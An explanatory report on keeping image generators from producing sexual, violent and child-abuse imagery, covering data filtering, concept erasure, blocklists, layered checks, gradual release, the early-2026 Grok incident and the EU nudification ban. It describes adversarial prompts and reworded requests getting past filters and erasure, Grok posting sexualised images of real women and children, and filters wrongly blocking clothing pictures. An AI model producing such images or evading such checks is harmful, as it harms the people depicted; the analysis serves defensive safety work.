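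With the weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" came within 1% of their original values, and the model's pictures were closer to those of the copy trained on unfiltered data. But weighting can only repeat pictures that survived filtering. If the filters removed most pictures of women in swimsuits, women appear in the weighted training data as often as before but in a narrower range of clothes and settings.

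OpenAI had more complete success with a narrower goal, stopping the model from copying its training pictures. It ran an early model on 50,000 prompts from the training data and found a few hundred copies, all of pictures that had many near-duplicates in the collection. Removing near-duplicates shrank the collection by almost a quarter. OpenAI then trained a new model, repeated the test and found no copies. By the rule of three, that puts the copying rate for similar prompts below about 0.006%. People also slightly preferred the pictures from a model trained without the duplicates.

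### Why filtered models still produce sexual images

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters that removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data, and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content and hateful images. This left more data to train on and reduced the model's bias against drawing women, who had appeared in a disproportionate share of the sexual pictures that the broad filters removed. However, early versions of DALL·E 3 could still produce sexual images, so OpenAI had to rely more on the safety stack.

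Stricter filtering doesn't guarantee a clean model either. Stability AI trained the Stable Diffusion 2 series without pictures that a classifier had scored as very likely to be sexual, but other researchers later showed that the models could still produce explicit images. *ART*, the automatic search for harmless-looking prompts with harmful results, tested one of these models, Stable Diffusion 2.1. In the sexual category, 62% of the prompts that passed the text checks led to at least one flagged image out of five, compared with 61% for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5.

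These figures don't show that the filtering was useless. The software searched for prompts separately on each model, and an image counted as harmful if any of six detectors flagged it. The detectors also gave conflicting results about which model was worse. One flagged 78 images from the older model and 46 from the filtered one, while another flagged 93 and 138.

Friedrich and colleagues made a cleaner comparison because they varied only the training data. Even the version trained without any unsafe pictures produced many unsafe pictures from their adversarial prompts. On safe prompts, it did about as well as the other versions, so filtering made no visible difference there. Yet protecting users who write safe prompts was one of OpenAI's reasons for filtering its training data.

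### Keeping children and sexual content apart

Removing abuse images from the training data is necessary but not enough, because a model may still combine children with adult sexual content after learning each separately, an ability called compositional generalization. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) proposes that no model should learn both subjects. Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, wrote the proposal with the nonprofit All Tech Is Human and several AI companies.

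The proposal asks developers of open-source models to make "best efforts" to keep pictures of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content. As evidence that models combine concepts, Thorn cites the experiment by Okawa and colleagues with coloured circles and triangles. Their formula also shows why separation could work. If a picture needs two abilities, and the model has probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ of acquiring them at each training step, the probability that it has both after *t* steps is

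*P* = (1 − (1 − *p*₁)^*t*) × (1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*t*)

If nothing in the data teaches the second ability, *p*₂ is zero, and so is *P*, however long training lasts. But if a filter misses 6% of the relevant pictures, and *p*₂ falls to 6% of its earlier value as a result, the model can still acquire the ability in about 17 times as many steps.

Real filters miss some pictures of children. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures, and the best found 94% of the children. In a collection of billions of pictures, missing the other 6% would leave millions of pictures of children.

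They then trained models on filtered and unfiltered data and tested whether each could draw a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. Filtering made this harder, but a filtered model was still very likely to produce such an image within 12 attempts. The children it drew also looked at least six years older. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives limited protection when the developer keeps the model's parameters private, and none when anyone can download them.

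Glasses are an imperfect stand-in for forbidden concepts, because a model may combine them with a child more easily or less easily. Filtering more broadly can work, but it can leave a model that few customers would want. Creţu and colleagues mention an earlier model whose developers removed all pictures of people from its training data and afterwards couldn't get it to draw a person.

Eleven companies have committed to the principles behind the proposal: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The principles require them only to address the risk of having children and adult sexual content in the same training data, and Meta (2024) adopted them "to be applied as appropriate". Stability AI went further and explicitly promised to separate the two kinds of content in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*.

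Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, Thorn's first annual progress report, collected the companies' own accounts of what they had done.

| Company | What it reported about training data |
|---|---|
| Metaphysic | Separates sexual content from depictions of children |
| Google | Removes abuse images at several stages, using digital fingerprints and classifiers |
| Meta | Filters out abuse images, except from sources that people have fully reviewed or that have standard protections |
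| OpenAI | Removes abuse images and other harmful content |
| Mistral AI | Removes all nudity, but has no image generator of its own |
| Anthropic | Has begun to filter out sexual content, but has no image generator |
| Civitai, Invoke | Train no models of their own |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Stability AI | Referred to their own published reports |

Only Metaphysic, which made video for film studios, described the separation that Thorn recommends. It said that its detector for sexual content was about 95% accurate and that its tools for estimating age did less well. Google, Meta and OpenAI may also separate the two kinds of content without having mentioned it, and Thorn did not audit any of the answers. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, said that combining concepts remained a real risk and that more companies needed measures against it.

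A developer can also achieve separation by removing all adult sexual content from its training data, which avoids having to estimate anyone's age. Runway, a video company that isn't among the eleven, says it screens its data so that its models don't train on sexual content involving minors or adults (McDowell, 2026, *Our Approach to Child Safety*).

### Removing a concept after training

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have developed methods, known as concept erasure, for removing a concept from a trained model. An early one is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023. Diffusion software normally exaggerates the prompt's effect on the network's predictions. ESD instead trains the network to move its predictions away from one chosen concept.

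The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original network and trains a second copy. If *c* is the text for the unwanted concept, and *ε*(*x*ₜ, *c*) and *ε*(*x*ₜ) are the noise predictions for the picture *x*ₜ with and without that text, training minimises the average of

‖*ε*_new(*x*ₜ, *c*) − [*ε*_old(*x*ₜ) − *η* × (*ε*_old(*x*ₜ, *c*) − *ε*_old(*x*ₜ))]‖²

The part in square brackets is the target, and the number *η* sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the old network predicts 2 for one pixel without the text and 5 with it. The text raises the prediction by 3, so with *η* = 1 the new network learns to predict 2 − 3 = −1. Given the text *c*, the new network moves the image away from the concept. The method needs no new pictures because the old network supplies the targets.

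Other methods skip most of this training and directly edit the layers that connect words to visual features. Both approaches change the network's weights, so the change remains when someone downloads the model and runs it without a safety stack.

Erasure training teaches the network a new response to particular words. The network may still have the knowledge needed to draw the concept, much as the small models that Park and colleagues studied had abilities that ordinary prompts didn't reveal. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) reports that many erasure methods remain tied to the developer's wording, so the concept can reappear when a request uses different words with the same meaning. *VisualErase* (2026) describes later methods that try to fix this by covering more related wording and training against adversarial prompts.

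Zhang and colleagues tested nine ways of making Stable Diffusion 1.4 safer, including several erasure methods. Some worked well on one kind of harm but struggled to suppress several at once. Methods that retrained the network did better than those that only edited or steered it during generation. MACE, one of the retraining methods, gave strong protection in nearly every category but damaged picture quality more than most. All the methods had trouble with copyrighted characters, which can look very different from one picture to the next.

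*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows the same trade-off in a comparison of methods for removing artistic styles. ESD removed them fairly thoroughly but made the model's pictures noticeably worse, while two gentler methods, RECE and SPEED, preserved quality but sometimes failed to remove the style. The researchers report that their own method avoids both problems and can remove up to 100 celebrities at once. Celebrities are easier to remove than violence, though, because a name identifies one face, and nobody can list all the words and scenes that might lead to a violent picture.

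A developer therefore has to test a model that has had a concept erased about as thoroughly as an ordinary one, and also check what else the erasure changed. *Beyond Text Prompts* points out that most benchmarks measure how strongly a method removes the target, but seldom measure whether the model can still draw things that resemble the target.

Erasure is already in use. In 2024, Civitai, a website that hosts models made by other people, told Thorn that it used small add-ons to suppress unwanted concepts in models it ran on its own servers (Portnoff, 2024, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*). It trained an add-on for each concept and merged them into one. It also let users run certain models only on its servers, where it could apply the add-ons and its filters. Civitai said that finding the models that needed this treatment was very manual work.

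### Restricting what users can ask for

A developer can limit the prompts that reach the network without changing the network itself. The simplest way is a blocklist. Blocking 1,000 of the 49,408 tokens in early Stable Diffusion's vocabulary would rule out about 78% of all full-length prompts, but this would only reduce their number from about 10^352 to about 10^351.

Blocklists are still useful because people who want a forbidden picture often just name it. Zhang and colleagues found existing lists too narrow and wrote one for their own 14 categories of risk. When they applied it to prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of their prompts that led to a risky picture fell from 79.0% to 11.9%. The share fell from 97.6% to 2.1% for explicit pornography, but only from 78.9% to 29.4% for a mixed category of disturbing images.

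The researchers wrote the list to fit their own collection of prompts, so it would probably catch fewer risky prompts in a new collection. Disguised prompts got past it much more often. The collection contains only risky prompts, so the test couldn't measure how many acceptable requests the list would block.

Rewriting a prompt restricts the user less than refusing it. ChatGPT removed the names of public figures from prompts for DALL·E 3, described branded objects in generic terms, and added details about people the user had not described. The image model then received text in a fairly uniform style, which is easier to test than whatever users type. But the language model that rewrites the prompts can make mistakes. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human features to things that weren't human.

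OpenAI could have rewritten prompts more carefully. It scored several set-ups on how well their rewritten prompts followed its guidelines for describing people. The released version scored 64.0, and a second round of rewriting by another language model would have raised that to 77.1. OpenAI left out the second round to keep the product fast and simple.

Fixed templates reduce the number of possible pictures far more. If a greeting card website lets customers choose one of 50 subjects, one of 20 settings and one of 10 styles, and doesn't let them type or upload anything, there are 10,000 possible prompts. If the developer also allows only 20 seeds, the product can make 200,000 pictures, and a person who spent five seconds on each could check them all in about 278 hours.

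Such a product could pass the ideal test if the checker made no mistakes and the developer never changed the model. But a developer who has checked all 200,000 pictures could store them and switch the model off. Random seeds would make the pictures varied and unpredictable again, and a single box for free text would bring back nearly the whole space of prompts. Templates suit cards, avatars and product backgrounds, but not a general service like ChatGPT, whose users expect to describe whatever they like.

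### Lost uses and relearned concepts

All these restrictions also block pictures that people have good reasons to want. A medical teacher may need an anatomical drawing or a picture of a wound, an artist may want a nude, and a news magazine may want to illustrate a war. A safety stack can make exceptions for such users or take a picture's context into account, but exceptions don't help if the model never learned what a wound looks like.

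The losses also affect related concepts. After Creţu and colleagues filtered out images of children, their models had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and prompts for "woman" and "mother" were less likely to produce young women. Developers have to test ordinary requests as well as forbidden ones to find such side effects, which adds new tests even though the restriction makes some others unnecessary.

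How long a restriction lasts depends on who controls the weights. If a company keeps them private and doesn't offer customers further training, a removed concept stays removed until the company changes the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can train the concept back in. Creţu and colleagues found that further training on pictures of children undid most of the effect of filtering, and could restore a concept even when the filtering had been perfect. They didn't test models that had a concept erased after training, but such a model would probably relearn the concept at least as easily, because it has already learned it once.

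Filtering and erasure can still make an open-weight model safer for people who use it unmodified, but they do little against someone willing to retrain it. OpenAI was willing to filter DALL·E 2's training data so broadly because teaching a model something new is easy, and it is just as easy for anyone who has downloaded an open model's weights.

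## Can checks during use and gradual release replace testing beforehand?

Filtered and edited models can still produce many forbidden images, and nobody can list them all in advance. But a service can check each requested image before the user sees it, so the developer doesn't have to judge every possible image. OpenAI's users request about 4 billion images a week, which is a lot to check but far fewer than the number of possible images. A company can also release a new model to a few people first and fix problems before giving more people access.

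Checks during use and gradual release both work on real requests, so the developer doesn't have to guess what people will ask for. But some harmful images reach people.

### One request through OpenAI's checks

Suppose somebody uploads a photograph of a mayor and asks ChatGPT to show him accepting an envelope of cash. OpenAI describes these steps for ChatGPT Images 2.5:

1. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policy. If it finds a violation, ChatGPT refuses, and the image model never receives the request.
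2. If the request gets through, a program called a safety reasoning model examines the text and the photograph together. The photograph is harmless by itself, so a check that looked only at the photograph would miss the problem.
3. The image model generates the picture.
4. The safety reasoning model examines the finished picture and blocks it if it breaks the policy.
5. Later, other checks look for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts responsible.

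The first check avoids the computation needed to generate an image, but it relies on a prediction of what the picture will look like. The last check examines the picture itself, so it can catch nudity or gore that wasn't in the prompt. This makes it the most useful check for people who type innocent prompts.

A check can also lead to a different picture instead of a refusal. When a classifier flagged a DALL·E 3 picture as too sexual, OpenAI's software ran the prompt again with a setting that steered the model away from the flagged content. For the thinking mode of Images 2.0, OpenAI trained the model to turn harmful requests into safe ones before generating an image.

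Google publishes much less about its checks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for Nano Banana 2, lists several kinds of safety training and mentions filters in the product, but doesn't explain what the filters check or how often they fail. The card reports nine measures of picture quality, with margins of error, but no safety scores.

Outsiders know even less about xAI's checks on Grok. Most of the public information is about restrictions that X, the social network where many people use Grok, announced in January 2026 after a scandal. With so little published, outsiders cannot tell whether Google's or xAI's checks fail more or less often than OpenAI's.

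Stricter checks also block more acceptable pictures. A user who makes fashion pictures wrote in *Nano Banana Pro*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, that the safety filter was blocking entire categories of clothing and forcing people back to expensive photo shoots. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but at 4 billion images a week, a check that wrongly blocked 1% of acceptable pictures would block about 40 million a week.

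### Do the layers fail together?

If two filters each miss 10% of violations, and their misses are independent, only 10% × 10% = 1% of violations get past both. If they miss exactly the same pictures, the second filter adds nothing and 10% get through. The general rule is

*P*(both miss) = *P*(first misses) × *P*(second misses, given that the first missed)

The last term is usually higher than the second filter's average miss rate, because some violations are hard for any filter to recognise. Suppose 90% of violations are easy to recognise and each filter misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each filter misses 82% of those. Each filter then misses 10% of all violations. About 6.8% get past both filters, even if the filters err independently within each group. Adding a third filter of the same quality would reduce this only to about 5.5%, whereas multiplying the three filters'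 average miss rates gives 0.1%.

In OpenAI's results for Images 2.0, somewhat more violations got past both the prompt check and the image check in standard mode than if the two checks had failed independently. In thinking mode, the two checks missed 242 and 107 of the 464 violating images. If those failures were independent, 56 images would be expected to get past both checks, and 58 did.

Those two checks therefore look nearly independent in thinking mode. But the model's tendency to make requests safe is also a layer of protection, and its failures were not independent of those of the other layers.

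| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that broke the policy | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those that got past both checks | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Undetected violations, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode produced about 70% fewer violating images from the same prompts, but undetected violations barely changed as a share of all images. That share would have fallen to about 0.26% if the checks had still missed only 3.9% of violating images. Most likely, the model produced safe images for the obvious requests, which the checks would mostly have caught anyway, and still produced violating images for the difficult ones.

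OpenAI uses the same safety reasoning model to check the inputs and the finished picture, so a gap in the model's training could weaken both checks. A developer could reduce this risk by using a model with different training data for each check.

### Releasing a model to a few people first

Gradual release limits how many people a failure can affect before the developer learns about it. If a developer has generated 10,000 images from realistic prompts without a violation, the rule of three puts the violation rate probably below three in 10,000. At that rate, a week of 4 billion images could still include up to 1.2 million violations. If the developer limits the next stage to 100,000 images, the limit is about 30 violations, and the developer can stop to fix the cause when the first ones appear. If the service grows at most tenfold after each stage without violations, it would reach 4 billion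 images in six stages.

Gradual release works only if the developer notices violations and each new group of users wants much the same pictures as the last.

OpenAI released DALL·E 2 gradually, starting with a small group of trusted users in April 2022. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reports that these users had made more than 3 million images by May 18. Fewer than 0.05% of the images they downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts involved. Confirmed violations therefore made up less than about 0.015% of downloaded or shared images, or one in 6,700.

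OpenAI improved its text filters and automatic detection during the preview. It planned to admit up to 1,000 new people a week. At that pace, reaching a million users would have taken 19 years, and Jang wrote that the company hoped to admit people faster. Later in the preview, OpenAI began rejecting uploaded photographs with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. Users had flagged biased pictures, which helped OpenAI develop and assess a change to how DALL·E 2 handled prompts such as "firefighter". After the change, people in an internal evaluation were 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

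The flag count leaves out pictures that a user saw but neither downloaded nor shared. It also leaves out violations that nobody flagged. If *s* is the flagged share, *p* is the precision of the flags and *r* is their recall, the true violation rate is

*q* = *s* × *p* / *r*

With *s* at 0.05% and *p* at 30%, the violation rate is about 0.017% if the flags catch 90% of violations, but 0.15% if they catch only 10%. OpenAI didn't publish what share the flags caught. The trusted users could also lose their access for violations, so a low rate among them was only weak evidence about the general public.

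In 2023, OpenAI tested an early version of DALL·E 3 with a small number of people on ChatGPT and some trusted users on the chat service Discord. After analyzing more than 100,000 requests, it added the new safeguards for public figures. It also found that the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so it had ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people when rewriting prompts.

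A trial with 100,000 requests has a 95% chance of including any failure that happens at least once in about 33,000 requests, although somebody still has to recognise it. That is enough to find common failures, such as adding celebrities the user didn't ask for. A failure that happens once in 10 million requests would probably not appear in the trial, but would happen about 400 times a week at OpenAI's current scale.

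Gradual release also changes who is harmed. Disturbing pictures that testers would have seen, knowing the risk, may instead reach users who asked for something innocent. The people in the pictures may not use the product at all, and never agreed to take part in a trial. OpenAI asked DALL·E 2's early users not to share realistic faces while it worked on the model's biases, and Jang believed that this had limited potential harm. Such a rule can also protect the people in the pictures, but it depends on cooperation, which the most dangerous users are the least likely to give.

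### Learning from failures in use

Records of real use can improve the next round of testing. OpenAI studied how harm occurred in its live products, then changed its evaluations to put more weight on whether the result would really be harmful and less on whether it matched a listed category. Google tests new image models on kinds of request that were popular with older ones, but its model card describes doing this only to test picture quality.

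Software that reviews activity afterwards can take longer than a live check, because no user is waiting for a picture, and it can examine a whole conversation or account. That should help catch a user who reaches a forbidden picture through a series of small edits. For biological risks, OpenAI combines advanced reasoning models with human reviewers and gives them the image monitor's findings. Closing an account prevents further misuse there, but it doesn't remove pictures the user has already saved.

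Outsiders find failures too, but their reports help only if the company acts on them. Mindgard's report about ChatGPT initially received an automated reply. Companies can encourage reports with bug bounties, payments to people who find flaws. But a bounty for getting a model to make sexual images of children would pay people to commit a crime, unless the law exempted them.

Other tools help people recognise a generated picture after it has spread. OpenAI labels its files with C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a picture came from. Metadata can disappear when someone takes a screenshot, so OpenAI now also uses SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that is part of the picture itself. Google reported that people had used the SynthID check in its Gemini app more than 20 million times in a little over three months, according to PetaPixel's *Google Rolls Out Pro AI Image Features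 for Everyone* (2026).

The EU has required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content since August 2, 2026, as the European Commission explains in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

A mark could help the mayor prove that the picture with the envelope is fake. It helps a woman in a fake nude picture much less, because the picture can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake. A missing mark also doesn't prove that a picture is real, since anyone running an open-weight model can leave the mark out.

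### Grok in early 2026

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress real women and children in photographs, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. Interest surged on December 31, after Elon Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, the account posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the previous nine, according to the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

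The *Times* ran 525,000 of the images through two programs, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, examined a random sample. The European nonprofit AI Forensics published a third analysis, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| Analysis | Images examined | What it counted | Share of images |
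|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

The different definitions probably explain much of the spread. Even the lowest figure amounts to about 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center estimated just over 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including those of men and children. Its sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, and from this it estimated that Grok had produced about 23,000. Counting only sampling error, the range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

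*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 pictures as child sexual abuse material. But the Center's definition of a sexualised image included people in underwear or swimwear, so some of the pictures may not meet the legal definition.

On January 3, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent repairs. X did not restrict image generation on the account to paying users until January 8. At the average rate for the nine-day surge, the account produced about 200,000 more sexualised images of women for each day of delay. About a week later, X announced that nobody could use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for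 bikinis but still produced images with leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

In these failures, users got the pictures by asking for them directly, without needing a rare seed or a disguised prompt. If a model complies with half of such requests, five attempts have a 97% chance of exposing the problem. A short test before release would probably have been enough, without trying every combination. Either nobody ran one, or the company released the feature despite the results.

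Vergnolle argues that the company removed safeguards or never built them because it cared about speed, edginess and market value. According to internal documents reported by the *Washington Post*, which she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X and xAI didn't respond to the *Times*' request for comment.

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and several countries banned Grok, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened its case on January 12 and can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with no finding yet on those duties.

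The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission's own investigation was still pending in early December. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had mentioned Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Regulators can push a company to add safeguards, but most of the damage in this case was done in less than two weeks, and nearly a year has passed without a decision on whether X broke the law.

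### Models without checks

X could at least restrict Grok once the problem was public, but the developer of an open-weight model can't restrict copies that people have downloaded. It can't inspect the images those people generate, close their accounts or force them to install a fix.

Checks are also missing from many websites that run open models. Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing such models, hosts small web apps called Spaces that let visitors use a model in a browser. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) identified nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces on June 25, 2026. When given an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked directly for a version without her top, seven of the nine models produced one.

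Nine models are too few to estimate how many open models would do the same, but these were among the easiest for the public to find. Only 3% of the audited Spaces showed any sign of checks on finished pictures. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* notes that ChatGPT and Gemini have safeguards meant to block such requests.

To learn what people wanted from these tools, AI Forensics also set up Spaces that recorded requests but generated nothing. They received more than 1,000 requests in seven days. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. AI Forensics reported that 95% targeted women and 6.7% targeted a minor. The requests show that a tool without checks can attract this kind of use within days. The percentages don't apply to ChatGPT, because people who try an unfamiliar editing tool on Hugging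 Face aren't typical of everyone who edits pictures.

The method also avoids a legal problem, because the researchers could measure demand for illegal pictures without producing any. However, they learned nothing about what a model would have drawn.

Two days after the study appeared, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published a letter to Hugging Face questioning what the company was doing to protect women and children. Hugging Face's policies already prohibited such images. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce them, and argued that Hugging Face could use a similar system across its site.

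Testing by the host would be useful because a model's description can be misleading. *Open Models, Open Risks* (Han, 2026) reports that some models looked harmless until systematic evaluation showed they were unsafe. Hugging Face could remove or filter a Space that failed such a test, but it has no control over copies of the model on people's own computers.

The developer of an open-weight model can still release it gradually by offering it as an online service first and publishing the parameters later. The developer would then find some failures while it can still fix them. But it cannot take back the parameters once they are published, so testing and limits on what the model can draw matter more for open-weight models than for ones that stay on a company's servers.

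### The EU ban on nudification systems

On December 2, 2026, the EU banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban.

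The ban doesn't require a perfect model. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a system is illegal if its purpose is to make such images. A general image tool is illegal if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and if the tool also lacks adequate safeguards that reliably prevent them and correct reported misuse. Safeguards suggested in the law's introduction include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering finished pictures and detecting abuse.

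This is much easier to meet than the ideal test, because a developer only has to show that safeguards "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the likelihood" of banned images. A finite test can provide evidence of that, at least for images of adults. A model that undresses a person on direct request, as seven of the nine did, would seem to fail unless the provider had added effective checks around it. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until January 8, 2027.

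Vergnolle questions whether new rules are the best answer when the EU hasn't vigorously enforced the ones it had. The ban also has a practical problem, because a developer needs evidence that its safeguards reliably prevent child sexual abuse material, but EU law doesn't guarantee a defence for testers who generate it. In a member state without such a defence, the developer has to rely on indirect evidence for these images, which are the most serious under the ban.
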